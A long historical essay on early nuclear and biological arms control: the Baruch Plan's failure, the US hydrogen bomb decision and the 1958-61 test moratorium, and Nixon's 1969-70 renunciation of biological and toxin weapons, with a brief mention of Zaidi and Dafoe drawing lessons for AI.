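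Baruch brought the matter to a vote on 30 December, and the UN commission approved a report containing his main demands by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch* (Truman 1947), the president called the result a tribute to the fairness of the proposal. To Moscow, it must have shown how easily the Soviet Union could be outvoted without its veto. Skobel'tsyn had already predicted that an international authority would "in reality, probably" be American.

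The Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council, so the vote settled nothing. OSTI's *International Control*, an Energy Department history, describes the plan as dead by early 1947, although diplomats kept debating it. By mid-1947, Oppenheimer himself was asking Baruch's successor to withdraw from the talks. United Nations records from 1948 show the Soviet side still calling for a ban on atomic weapons first. That year the United States proposed suspending the commission's work, and the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan over Soviet objections.

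### Was it a real offer?

The U.S. Congress's 1972 study *The Baruch Plan* describes the plan as an early and serious attempt at control. Some historians regard it as propaganda that Baruch designed to be rejected. The plan's stages, which let the United States keep its bombs until controls were in place, don't show which view is right, because a sincere government would also want to see the controls work first.

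Some evidence suggests that Baruch was sincere. In May 1946 he wrote to senior American commanders, including Admiral William Leahy, asking for ideas on atomic control and on how to outlaw war altogether. He also wanted the plan to include general disarmament, which would have been an odd addition if he meant it only as a debating tactic. But he made little effort to compromise. His team leaked stories to the press that it could not accept Gromyko's plan, and he worried over small shifts in public opinion. In Zaidi and Dafoe's reading, most historians conclude that Baruch thought his terms were the best the United States could safely offer. If Moscow refused them, he expected the United States to dominate in atomic weapons for decades.

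The veto is a better test of how much Baruch wanted an agreement than the stages are, because the United States would have lost almost nothing by giving way on it. Acheson and Wallace both saw this. If a great power broke the treaty and started building bombs, the others would be free to respond, by war if necessary, whatever the Security Council's rules. A negotiator who badly wanted agreement could have traded the point for something useful, but Baruch refused. He may not have wanted a deal much, or he may have praised the no-veto rule so loudly in public that he could no longer retreat.

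Truman seems to have been sincerely interested in international control early in 1946, but he had lost faith in it by the middle of the year, as he came to believe that concessions would not restrain Soviet foreign policy. According to an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, he refused to give up the American weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own. He picked Baruch largely to please Congress and conservative opinion, and soon regretted it.

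Acheson has the strongest claim to have sincerely wanted international control. *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (Chace 1996) portrays him as shaken by Hiroshima and anxious to prevent an arms race. Yet he too had hardened by the autumn. *Memorandum of Conversation* (Lindsay 1946) records that on 8 November he agreed with Baruch's staff that there was no advantage in raising the easy questions first. Starting with the hardest questions is a reasonable way to find out whether a deal is possible, but it also works well if the aim is to get a refusal on record.

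The Soviet offer was no more sincere, since Stalin's crash programme to build a bomb never paused. His government had no reason to expect the United States to disarm first, and historians think it made the proposal for propaganda and perhaps to learn more about the American programme. The Soviet Union later made concessions on inspection, after Skobel'tsyn warned about how its old position looked.

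The Acheson-Lilienthal report was probably a sincere plan to give up the American lead. Baruch's version was still a real offer, because the United States would have found it very hard to back out if Stalin had accepted. By the summer, though, hardly anyone in charge of the plan was trying to make it easier for the Soviet Union to accept.

### Why the support was so fragile

Zaidi and Dafoe find it remarkable that the proposal got as far as it did. It asked states to accept an international body much more powerful than the United Nations, and it became official US policy within a year of Hiroshima. They explain this partly by the shock of the bomb and the war, and partly by an alliance of people who wanted different things. The atomic scientists feared an arms race. Byrnes wanted to keep atomic diplomacy in his own department and away from Congress. Other officials hoped to satisfy the public,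 and to blame Moscow if the talks failed.

Such an alliance could break up quickly. In February 1946 newspapers revealed that Soviet spies had sought atomic secrets, and support for international control fell among voters and officials. Individual officials also changed their minds. The wartime secretary of war, Henry Stimson, at first wanted the Soviet Union to liberalise in return for atomic information. By September 1945 he had dropped that condition and favoured a direct agreement with Moscow. He was about to retire, and Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that officials who are leaving office may be more willing to back idealistic policies. Stimson and Byrnes both acted near the end of their influence, though two cases are weak evidence for a general rule.

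In surveys from September 1945, about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, even though 90% thought other countries would soon have it.

Secrecy also did damage by helping Groves win arguments about how long the monopoly would last. He implied that his opponents lacked the facts, and the project's rules kept Bush and others from challenging him openly. His confidence mattered because a government that expects to stay ahead for twenty years has little reason to bargain. The secrecy was also inconsistent. In August 1945 Groves supported publication of the Smyth Report, an official account of the bomb project, thinking it would be of little use to the Soviet Union. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. Groves had a passage about an unexpected reactor problem cut from the second edition, but Soviet readers found it by comparing the two editions.

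The scientists did much to shape the plan but had very little influence on what happened to it. Oppenheimer taught the other consultants the physics and wrote much of the report, which could hardly have existed without him. But the same expertise led the group to put too much hope in denaturing. Politicians also found the scientists naive or suspect. Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist" after a bad meeting in 1945 and kept him at a distance afterward. When Truman appointed Baruch, the scientists were unprepared and had no effective reply. They also spent much of 1946 fighting for civilian control of atomic energy at home, which left them less time to examine the international plan.

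Zaidi and Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan to draw lessons for technologies such as AI, and they caution that their study covers one episode and relies mainly on American sources. Their account of how American officials behaved is therefore better supported than their account of Soviet motives.

### Could any version have succeeded?

Chace suggests that the Cold War might never have happened if Acheson had succeeded. That attributes a lot to Baruch's changes. Removing them would have ended the quarrel over the veto, but the original Acheson-Lilienthal report also began with a survey of raw materials and let the United States keep its bombs until late in the process, so the Soviet objection to the stages applied to both versions. Gromyko's sequence, which put disarmament first, was no more likely to be accepted in Washington, where officials were counting on the bomb to offset the Red Army while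 American troops went home.

A weaker agreement, never to use atomic bombs in war, would have been easier to reach. In October 1945, 67% of Americans wanted the great powers to make such an agreement. But it would have let both sides keep building bombs, and the consultants had already explained why nobody would trust it for long.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have been enough. They think international control would have required a much larger change, such as in the balance of military power or the rivalry over Europe and Asia. It might also have been possible if Stalin had died in late 1945 and more accommodating leaders had come to power. Gromyko reached a similar conclusion forty years later. He was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his.

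## 1949 to 1963: the hydrogen bomb and the pause in nuclear testing

In October 1949 the American government's senior nuclear scientists advised against building the hydrogen bomb. President Truman overruled them three months later, and the United States tested its first hydrogen device in 1952. In 1958 the United States agreed to pause nuclear testing, and for almost three years neither it nor the Soviet Union tested a nuclear weapon. Many supporters of the pause hoped it would preserve the American lead, whereas renouncing the hydrogen bomb would have meant giving up any lead the United States had in that field.

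Ordinary atomic bombs release energy by splitting uranium or plutonium. In a hydrogen bomb, an atomic bomb sets off fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap, and designers who can ignite it can make the explosion larger by adding more. Scientists in the 1940s called this weapon the "Super" and expected it to be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

### A neglected project becomes urgent

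Between 1947 and 1949 hardly anyone worked on the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb. By Teller's count, three senior physicists, including himself, spent a combined total of about eleven months on it. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein 1989) describes how the scientists who later opposed the bomb had supported this slow research. In August 1949 even Teller put the Super last on a list of topics for a weapons meeting.

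American aircraft picked up debris from the Soviet atomic test, showing that the American monopoly on atomic weapons was over. "We are in a straight race with the Russians", a senior State Department official told the cabinet. Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, called for a hydrogen bomb effort on the scale of the wartime atomic bomb project. Two Berkeley physicists, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, went to Washington to lobby for the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super, and told Senator McMahon that the Soviets might already be ahead.

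They had little evidence, but argued that a country behind in ordinary atomic bombs had every reason to skip to the next weapon, and that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza was a leading expert on the light elements. But Kapitza had left the Soviet bomb project in 1945 and was out of favour with Stalin. Still, after four years of forecasts that had underestimated the Soviets, few people wanted to assume again that they would be slow. Los Alamos had planned on a Soviet atomic bomb in 1952. Its associate director, John Manley, now told the staff to stop assuming any timetable for the Soviets and to work as fast as the laboratory's resources allowed.

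### The scientists' advice

The Commission put the question to its General Advisory Committee, nine outside advisers chaired by Oppenheimer. Eight of them met at the end of October, and none favoured a crash programme. They put the chance of producing the weapon within five years at better than even, but warned that nobody could be sure a design would work without exploding one (General Advisory Committee, 1949). They were not advocating general disarmament, since in the same report they asked for more bomb material and more atomic weapons for the battlefield.

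Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted the United States to renounce the Super whatever the Soviet Union did. They thought it "should never be produced" because its only purpose was to devastate a vast area, so using it would mean deciding to kill huge numbers of civilians. They also warned that it might become "a weapon of genocide". If the Soviets built one anyway, they argued, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its existing atomic bombs.

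The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light". They proposed that the United States declare it wrong to start such a programme and invite other countries to join it in pledging not to build the weapon. The pledge would not need inspectors, because a country could not finish the weapon without testing it and others would probably detect the test. Because neither side would have to open its territory, the proposal avoided the problem that had defeated the Baruch Plan.

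The pledge had two weaknesses. A government could have done all the laboratory work in secret and stopped just short of a test, ready to break the pledge quickly. It would also have been hard to tell which tests violated the pledge, because the committee supported "boosted" atomic bombs, which burn a little hydrogen fuel to strengthen an ordinary atomic explosion. The debris from a large boosted bomb might have looked much like the debris from a hydrogen bomb.

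Galison and Bernstein find gaps in both positions. The scientists did not explain why they had backed slow research for more than two years and then turned against the weapon just as others demanded faster work. Neither group settled whether the United States would need a Super if the Soviet Union had one.

The five commissioners also split. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's memorandum to Truman, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), three opposed developing the bomb at that time. One of them, the physicist Henry Smyth, pointed out that it would be easier to reverse a refusal than a decision to go ahead at full speed. The remaining two commissioners, Strauss and Gordon Dean, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international control and build the bomb if that failed.

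### The case for building it

Teller told his colleagues that if the Soviets demonstrated a Super first, "our situation will be hopeless". The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) called a Soviet hydrogen bomb without an American one "intolerable". They thought the weapon might deter war, judged the cost affordable and expected other countries to develop it whether or not the United States did. They were less clear about how they would use it. Their chairman, General Omar Bradley, had told the scientists in October that its chief value was "psychological", and the Pentagon's liaison to the Commission admitted that military analysts had not thought deeply about its use.

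In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) made two arguments against publicly renouncing the hydrogen bomb that apply to almost any unilateral restraint. He argued that the Kremlin would not believe the renunciation, and that if the United States reversed it at a tense moment, this might look like a declaration of hostile intent. Smyth was right that the government could easily reverse a refusal at home, but Strauss saw that a reversal could be dangerous abroad.

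McMahon, in a long letter to Truman, attacked the moral distinction. He asked what difference there was between one Super that scorched 1,000 square miles and 143 atomic bombs that did the same. It was a fair question, but it also weakened the military case, because the United States could already make atomic bombs. Lee DuBridge, the physicist who ran Caltech and one of the six who signed the majority statement, worked out how small the gain might be:

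- The area a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a thousand times the energy destroys about a hundred times the area.
- Few targets are that large. DuBridge reckoned that 30 atomic bombs could destroy any realistic one about as well.
- Each Super would use up material and reactor time that could otherwise produce eight atomic bombs.

Allowing for other costs, he thought the Super would be only two or three times cheaper per unit of area destroyed, a small saving for a weapon that might not work.

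The scientists' argument was weakest on what the Soviet Union would do. Oppenheimer thought that the Soviet Union would not build the bomb if the United States did not. Acheson, by then secretary of state, asked how anyone could "persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm 'by example'". His objection is a good one against the majority's advice, but not against Fermi and Rabi's pledge or secret talks, because both depended on a Soviet reply. An essay in the New York Review of Books notes that neither government's representatives ever raised the question with the other's. Even Strauss, who had favoured talks on 9 November, did not mention them in his letter to Truman on the 25th.

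### Seven minutes in January

Truman gave the question to Acheson, Lilienthal and the defence secretary, Louis Johnson. By January 1950 senators were calling publicly for the bomb, and two of the three commissioners who had opposed it were wavering. Truman told an aide that a new paper from the Joint Chiefs "made a lot of sense". On 31 January the three men brought him their recommendation, which Lilienthal supported reluctantly, and Truman approved it in a seven-minute meeting.

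Truman (1950), in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, said the Atomic Energy Commission would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. In a poll from around that time, 73% favoured developing the hydrogen bomb and 18% opposed it, although about half of respondents would have preferred to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first.

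Formally, Truman had ordered only a study of whether the bomb was feasible. Acheson had wanted the recommendation to defer explicitly any decision on production, but Johnson objected and the clause was removed. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* includes a passage from the recommendation on whether a programme to test feasibility would prejudge the larger decisions. It did prejudge them, and six weeks after ordering the study, after the British physicist Klaus Fuchs had confessed to passing atomic secrets to Moscow, Truman ordered an all-out programme.

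At that point nobody knew how to build a hydrogen bomb. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) draws on a secret history that the physicist Hans Bethe wrote in 1952. Within months of Truman's decision, new calculations showed that the design Teller had favoured since the war would need enormous amounts of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, and that the reaction would probably die out anyway. In November 1950 Dean warned Congress that one hydrogen bomb might take the resources of 100 or 150 atomic bombs. Early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam solved the problem by proposing to use an atomic bomb to compress the fuel before it burned. Bethe, who had refused to work on the Super in 1949, then joined the project.

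If Truman had renounced the hydrogen bomb in 1950, he would have given up a design that could not work, but he would probably also have stopped the research that led to a workable one.

### The proposal to postpone the first test

In the spring of 1952 Acheson set up a panel on disarmament. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list Oppenheimer, Vannevar Bush and Allen Dulles, the deputy head of the CIA, among its members. Acheson wanted ideas about long-term arms control, but the panel tried to stop the first full-scale hydrogen test, codenamed Mike and due that autumn.

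The panel returned to Fermi and Rabi's idea. If neither country tested the weapon, neither could develop it, and the best time to agree on this was before anyone had shown that it worked. Bush and Oppenheimer also worried that a test would help the Soviet Union copy the weapon. The fallout would drift around the world, and they expected Soviet scientists to learn a lot from it.

No one supported the proposal. The new design had removed the technical doubts, and American troops had been fighting in Korea for two years. Acheson and the military wanted the bomb. Foster, the acting defence secretary, was asking in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* for the whole effort to be reassessed in light of recent progress. Even Smyth was now thinking about how to exploit the test for psychological effect.

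Truman wanted to delay the Mike test by a few days to keep it out of the presidential election, but the Commission's advisers thought even that too wasteful. The test took place on 1 November, three days before the vote. Since Truman could not comfortably postpone it by a week, he was unlikely to postpone it indefinitely for an agreement that nobody had proposed to Moscow.

Oppenheimer also suffered for opposing the bomb. In 1954 the Commission, chaired by Strauss, revoked his security clearance after a hearing that examined both his 1949 advice and his attempt to delay the Mike test. His case gave later advisers reason to be wary of opposing new weapons.

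### Would American restraint have slowed the Soviets?

The dates suggest that the United States had more time than its leaders believed.

| Step | United States | Soviet Union | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic test | July 1945 | August 1949 | 49 months |
| First test that burned hydrogen fuel | May 1951 | August 1953 | 27 months |
| First test of the two-stage design that Teller and Ulam proposed | November 1952 | November 1955 | about 37 months |
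| First two-stage bomb that an aircraft could carry | March 1954 | November 1955 | 20 months |

The first Soviet "hydrogen bomb", tested in August 1953, combined fission and fusion, but most of its yield of about 400 kilotons came from fission. The United States had exploded an all-fission bomb of about 500 kilotons nine months earlier, so it already had a weapon of comparable power.

If Soviet work had continued at the same pace, postponing Mike by a year would still have left the United States about two years ahead in two-stage designs. Washington had time to wait, but hardly anyone there believed it. Teller wrote in August 1952 that the Soviets might be much further along, and after Mike succeeded Strauss still denied that the United States had any lead. Officials had felt no urgency in 1948, when they overestimated their lead, but now they underestimated it and thought they could not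 wait.

Whether restraint would have slowed the Soviet programme depends on how independent that programme was. Hirsch and Mathews argue that the American Mike test revealed the secret. Debris from a two-stage bomb contains isotopes that show its fuel was highly compressed, and Bethe told them that a competent group could have worked this out. He thought such a group would have needed about the three years that passed between Mike and the Soviet test of 1955. British scientists did learn the principle this way, from debris that the Americans gave them after the 1955 Soviet test.

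Soviet recollections make the theory less convincing. Andrei Sakharov, the main designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that he and a colleague collected fresh snow after Mike, hoping to find traces of it, and that a chemist absent-mindedly poured the sample down the drain. Soviet designers arrived at the two-stage principle only in the spring of 1954, which would be surprising if they had found it in debris from late 1952. The large American tests of March 1954 may have given them a hint, since the size of the explosions alone showed that a much better design than their own was possible.

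The 1953 Soviet bomb depended less on American tests. Sakharov had devised it in 1948, more than a year before the American debate. Truman's announcement may have sped up the work, since the Soviet government formally ordered the bomb's development less than four weeks later. But Sakharov did not think American restraint would have stopped it. He wrote that Stalin would have seen a renunciation as either a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have continued in either case.

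Oppenheimer's hope that Moscow would follow an American example was therefore probably wrong. An American decision not to test would plausibly have delayed the Soviet two-stage bomb, though nobody can say by how long. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later argued that the United States may have missed a chance to head off the race. The evidence better supports his view that restraint carried little risk, since the American lead was real, than his view that it might have worked while Stalin lived.

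### From Bravo to the moratorium

The Bravo test in March 1954 changed public opinion. It exploded with nearly twice the predicted force and covered a Japanese fishing boat in fallout, and one of the crew died. President Eisenhower complained that the world would think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and considered offering the Soviets a moratorium on tests. Strauss, the Pentagon and the Joint Chiefs opposed it, and he dropped the idea. That October a British diplomat suggested making such an offer purely for propaganda, since Moscow was sure to refuse.

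In June 1957 Lawrence and Teller told Eisenhower that further tests would produce a "clean" bomb with little fallout. According to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*, he replied that the United States might want to share it with "the other fellow." Outside the Oval Office, Teller asked an aide to tell the president that sharing it would not be a good idea.

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik that October, Eisenhower brought in a new group of science advisers under James Killian, the president of MIT. In April 1958 they gave him a different argument for a test ban. The United States had carried out more than twice as many tests as the Soviet Union and had better-developed designs. A ban would preserve this advantage for some years, while continued testing would let the Soviets catch up. Strauss and Teller replied that the Soviets would cheat and that the American laboratories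 would lose their best people. But Eisenhower, who wanted to stop testing, could now defend a ban on military grounds.

The Soviet Union had its own reasons to want a pause in testing. On 31 March 1958 it announced that it was stopping, just after it had finished a large series of tests and just before the Americans began one. The United States completed its series and stopped on 31 October. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in the first days of November, and then both countries paused, each having arranged to have fresh data to study.

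### What could the instruments hear?

A mutually declared pause in testing had no inspectors, and turning it into a treaty depended on verification. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides met in Geneva and agreed that about 170 land stations and ten ships, along with inspections of suspicious events, would be enough to monitor a ban on explosions down to roughly five kilotons.

The agreement soon broke down. American underground tests that autumn produced weaker signals than the experts had assumed, so the same network would reliably detect only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Physicists then calculated that a bomb exploded in a very large underground cavity might produce a signal up to 300 times weaker. Soviet negotiators suspected that the Americans were inventing reasons to back out.

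The two sides then argued about how often foreign inspectors could visit the site of an unexplained tremor. The Americans at first wanted about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union and later came down to seven. The Soviets never offered more than three. The Americans feared that with too few visits, secret tests would go undetected, while the Soviets regarded the inspectors as spies.

Underground tests were difficult to detect from outside, but other kinds were much easier. In *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21*, Fisk told President Kennedy's disarmament adviser in 1961 that the United States had a 60 to 90% chance of detecting an underwater explosion as small as 0.2 to 0.4 kilotons near the Soviet Union or China.

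### Breakout, and a smaller agreement

The moratorium lasted longer than its terms required. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but it did not. As a hedge, American laboratories ran experiments that released less energy than a pound of TNT. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

On 1 September 1961, during a new crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing with two days' notice. It exploded more than fifty bombs in about ten weeks, including one of 50 megatons, the largest ever. The preparations must have taken months, so Soviet officials had been planning to resume testing while their diplomats were still talking in Geneva. The United States tested underground within two weeks but needed almost eight months to resume testing in the atmosphere. Kennedy said in March 1962 that the Soviets had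 made substantial gains but had not overtaken the United States, and that he could not let them carry out another such series without a response.

Soviet designers had kept developing ideas during the pause, which lasted nearly three years. New designs accumulate while testing is halted, so whichever side resumes first can test the backlog at once. A side that relies on a pause therefore has to keep its own test sites ready.

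The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned only tests that each side could verify from outside the other's territory. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but could still test underground. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and the American and Soviet militaries had just finished their largest test series. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate that the treaty would slow Soviet progress and prolong American superiority, because it pushed testing underground, where it was harder and the Americans had more experience. To win the support of the Joint Chiefs, Kennedy promised a vigorous underground programme and kept the ability to resume atmospheric tests.

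The treaty has lasted more than sixty years and ended most fallout. It did not stop weapons development, since each country carried out roughly twice as many tests after it as before.

### Freezing a lead

The formula for spending a lead assumed that the rival carried on at full speed. If the rival also slows down, to a fraction *r* of its normal pace, the formula becomes:

lead spent = (*r* − *s*) × *T*

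When both sides stop, *r* and *s* are both zero, so the leader *freezes* its lead instead of giving it up, however long the pause lasts. If a rival secretly keeps going at a quarter of its normal speed during a pause as long as this one, about 34 months, the leader loses eight and a half months of its lead.

Killian's advisers could recommend a halt to testing as a way of staying ahead because a mutual freeze can preserve the leader's advantage. Nobody could plausibly have defended the majority's advice in 1949 on those grounds. A government that wants time for safety work gives up less in a freeze than by slowing down alone, since its rival stops too. But the rival has to accept staying behind, and it has little reason to do so unless it gets something else from the pause. In 1958 the Soviets got a propaganda success and a halt to American tests at a convenient moment. By the time they resumed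 testing in 1961, they had evidently decided that these benefits were no longer enough.

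## 1969 to 1992: the United States gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and dispose of the ones it had, whatever other countries did. No major power had ever unilaterally renounced a whole class of its own weapons. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Russia admitted this only in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

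Biological weapons spread organisms that cause disease in people, animals or crops. The American programme began in 1942, with its main laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland and, from the 1950s, a production plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas. By the late 1960s the army had two lethal bacteria, three microbes meant to make people too ill to fight, and two toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. It also kept organisms that cause disease in food crops. Jonathan Tucker, an arms control specialist, describes this arsenal in *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000), a review of Ed Regis's history of the programme. In the largest of the 1964 trials over the Pacific, a cloud of bacteria drifted more than 60 miles before it stopped being infectious, so an attack on a whole city was feasible.

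The stockpile was small. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said it amounted to pounds rather than tons and put the cost of agents and delivery systems at $7 million a year. He must have left out the crop diseases, because replacing decayed stocks of wheat rust alone took 16 tons a year.

American officials did not know whether the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in this field. Wheeler said, "We don't know what the Soviets have, but they are interested." Nixon hoped his advisers knew more about the American weapons than about the Soviet ones.

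### Scandals over a different weapon

Most of the pressure on the programme came from accidents and arguments involving chemical weapons. In March 1968 nerve gas drifted out of the Dugway test site in Utah and killed thousands of sheep. In July 1969 a nerve gas leak at an American base on Okinawa sickened about two dozen people and revealed that the United States kept such weapons on the island, which Japan wanted back. Critics at home and abroad also attacked the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. When Sweden proposed a UN resolution that treated both as illegal, only Australia and Portugal joined the United States in voting against it.

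Congress tended to treat chemical and biological weapons as a single problem. In 1969 a Senate committee voted to cut the entire $16 million for offensive research on both (Wright, 1990, *Preventing a Biological Arms Race*). A law of 19 November 1969, enacted before Nixon announced his decision, restricted the transport, open-air testing, purchase and disposal of lethal chemical weapons and all biological ones (*Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs*, 1970).

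In the summer of 1969 Britain proposed a treaty banning biological weapons alone, while the Soviet Union and its allies wanted one treaty covering both biological and chemical weapons. The United States had no settled position on either idea because nobody had reviewed its policy for more than 15 years.

### The review

In April 1969 the Pentagon itself requested a review when Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, asked for an immediate study of the chemical and biological weapons programmes. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, ordered the study in May in National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59). Laird, a former congressman, could see that the programmes were in trouble. He objected from the start to the abbreviation CBW, for chemical and biological warfare, because he wanted to defend the chemical programme.

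Laird's own department then sent its contribution to the study so late that Kissinger had to extend the deadline to October, according to the document summaries in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Laird's civilian staff wanted to keep only defensive research, while the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the weapons. In August, a panel of Nixon's science advisers recommended that the United States give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks.

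Kissinger's National Security Council staff summarised the results for a meeting on 30 October. They wrote that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". It would take time to notice an attack, more time to strike back and still more for the enemy to fall ill, and by then a war between the superpowers would probably have become nuclear. Incapacitating germs might help against a poor country with no defences, but only if the United States used them first. According to minutes from the Nixon Library (2019), the officials sent the main report back for rewriting, with instructions to sort its eleven issues into three groups and to separate offensive research from defensive research more clearly.

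The National Security Council met on 18 November, a day after strategic arms talks with Moscow had opened in Helsinki. *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints the minutes and Kissinger's briefing for the president. Nixon could keep all the weapons, keep only the incapacitating ones, keep research for both attack and defence, or keep research for defence alone. Kissinger and every agency except the Joint Chiefs preferred the last option.

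Wheeler argued that the programme was cheap, that nobody could verify what an enemy had, and that being unable to respond to a biological attack would be a catastrophe. His most concrete argument was that the Pine Bluff plant could start production within 30 days, but would take two to three years to reopen once closed. He also weakened his case by telling the council that if an enemy used germs, the United States would have to answer with a massive conventional or nuclear attack, which it could do without any germs of its own.

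Lee DuBridge, whose calculations had failed to stop the hydrogen bomb twenty years earlier, was now Nixon's science adviser. He pointed out that a biological attack might take two weeks to become apparent and the retaliation another two weeks to take effect. Wheeler soon gave way, saying that the chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones and would like a minimal programme aimed at defence. Laird, who spoke later, said that biological weapons did not deter anyone and that the country should renounce them.

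### Private reasons and public ones

A week later Nixon told the public that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. The officials had cared much more about whether the weapons were useful. William Safire, one of Nixon's speechwriters, recalled him saying in private, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em."

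Tucker calls the public reasons "demonstrably false". American trials had shown that the weapons behaved fairly predictably, and none of the diseases in the arsenal passed readily from person to person, so they could not have started a plague. The criticism is fair as applied to the American stockpile. But Nixon was renouncing all biological weapons, including contagious ones, and his own officials were unsure about the risk. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), the final report of the review, warned that the effects would be hard to confine and that some agents could spread beyond the people first infected. DuBridge also mentioned possible epidemics at the meeting. Nixon exaggerated a real doubt, but that doubt was not decisive.

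Several other motives may have contributed. Laird wanted to protect chemical weapons, which the Pentagon valued much more than biological ones. He warned the council that "we are falling into a bad trap" because opponents of germ warfare would go on to oppose chemical warfare too. Nixon agreed to separate the two, and his order abolished the term CBW. Nixon also wanted credit, and asked for a positive statement that would show "the right leadership" while keeping national security in mind. Wright sees the decision partly as a compromise that conceded the least useful weapons to critics and let the United States continue using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

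Another argument for giving up biological weapons was that doing so would protect the American lead in other weapons. Few states could afford nuclear weapons, but germs were cheap, and a small country that mastered them could threaten a superpower. In October 1969 Han Swyter, a former Pentagon adviser, told a scientific symposium that the spread of these weapons would reduce the United States' nuclear and conventional advantage. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and old acquaintance of Kissinger's, had been making a similar case.

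The argument is persuasive, but it does not appear in Kissinger's briefing paper or in the minutes of 18 November, so its influence on Nixon is uncertain. It is also hard to reconcile with the trials in the Pacific. If the aim was to discourage poorer states, Washington was telling them that a weapon it knew to be effective was hardly worth having. Wright finds the precise reasons for the decision obscure. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*, a 2009 case study by Tucker and the historian Erin Mahan, attributes it to a combination of motives.

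The least disputed point is that the United States had substitutes for biological weapons. It could threaten cities with nuclear weapons and troops with chemical ones, and both acted faster.

### The argument over toxins

Nixon's statement did not mention toxins, and within weeks officials were arguing about whether he had renounced them. Toxins are chemicals, so they do not reproduce, and their victims cannot infect anyone else. But the army made its toxins by growing bacteria, in the same kind of factory that made biological weapons.

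The amounts were tiny, less than 15 pounds of lethal toxins and 100 pounds of incapacitating ones in bulk. The principle was more important, and on 29 January 1970 Kissinger's review group spent nearly an hour and a half on it. Kissinger asked what a toxin was, how it differed from nerve gas and what a disease was, and got rather poor answers. The group ended up with three options, which the papers in Mauroni's collection set out.

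| Option | What the United States could still make as a weapon | Who wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep toxins | Toxins made by any method | Admiral Thomas Moorer of the Joint Chiefs |
| Keep synthetic toxins | Only toxins that chemists could make without living organisms | Kissinger, DuBridge and the deputy defence secretary, David Packard |
| Give up toxins | None | The State Department, the arms control agency and the US Information Agency |

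Keeping all toxins would have meant running biological factories after renouncing biological weapons. Vincent McRae, from DuBridge's office, called this getting into biological production "by the back door". The second option, keeping only synthetic toxins, avoided that problem. Nobody could yet synthesise a useful toxin, so it would only have kept open the possibility of making them later. But a synthetic toxin is identical to a natural one, so a country could grow toxins in bacteria and claim to have synthesised them, and an inspector could not tell the difference from a sample.

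Kissinger still recommended the second option. He worried that if the United States gave up one chemical weapon, people would ask why it did not give up all of them. Meselson, who wrote *What Policy for Toxins?* for Kissinger (listed in the Meselson Archive's *Nixon Decisions 1969-1970*), wanted to renounce toxins altogether, as did the officials who would have had to defend the policy abroad. Nixon initialled the memo recommending the second option, but someone wrote "Option III" above his initials. On 14 February, the White House announced that the United States would give up all toxin weapons, however they were made.

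The simpler rule was easier to explain and gave other governments less reason for suspicion. The United States also gave up little by adopting it, because McRae and Kissinger had both concluded that toxins would be poor weapons for retaliation, since an enemy who used them first would already be wearing masks.

### What the United States kept

The United States kept some research as a hedge. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which put Nixon's decision into effect, confined the programme to defensive work such as immunisation, but allowed research into the "offensive aspects" of biological agents where that was necessary to work out a defence. For example, testing a vaccine against a weapon requires knowing what the weapon would be like.

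Wright points out that this rule depends on why scientists do the research, since the same experiment can serve attack or defence. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had rejected that kind of rule for atomic energy. Kissinger asked whether the other side could tell a defensive programme from a full one, and Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy replied that it could not without fairly full inspection.

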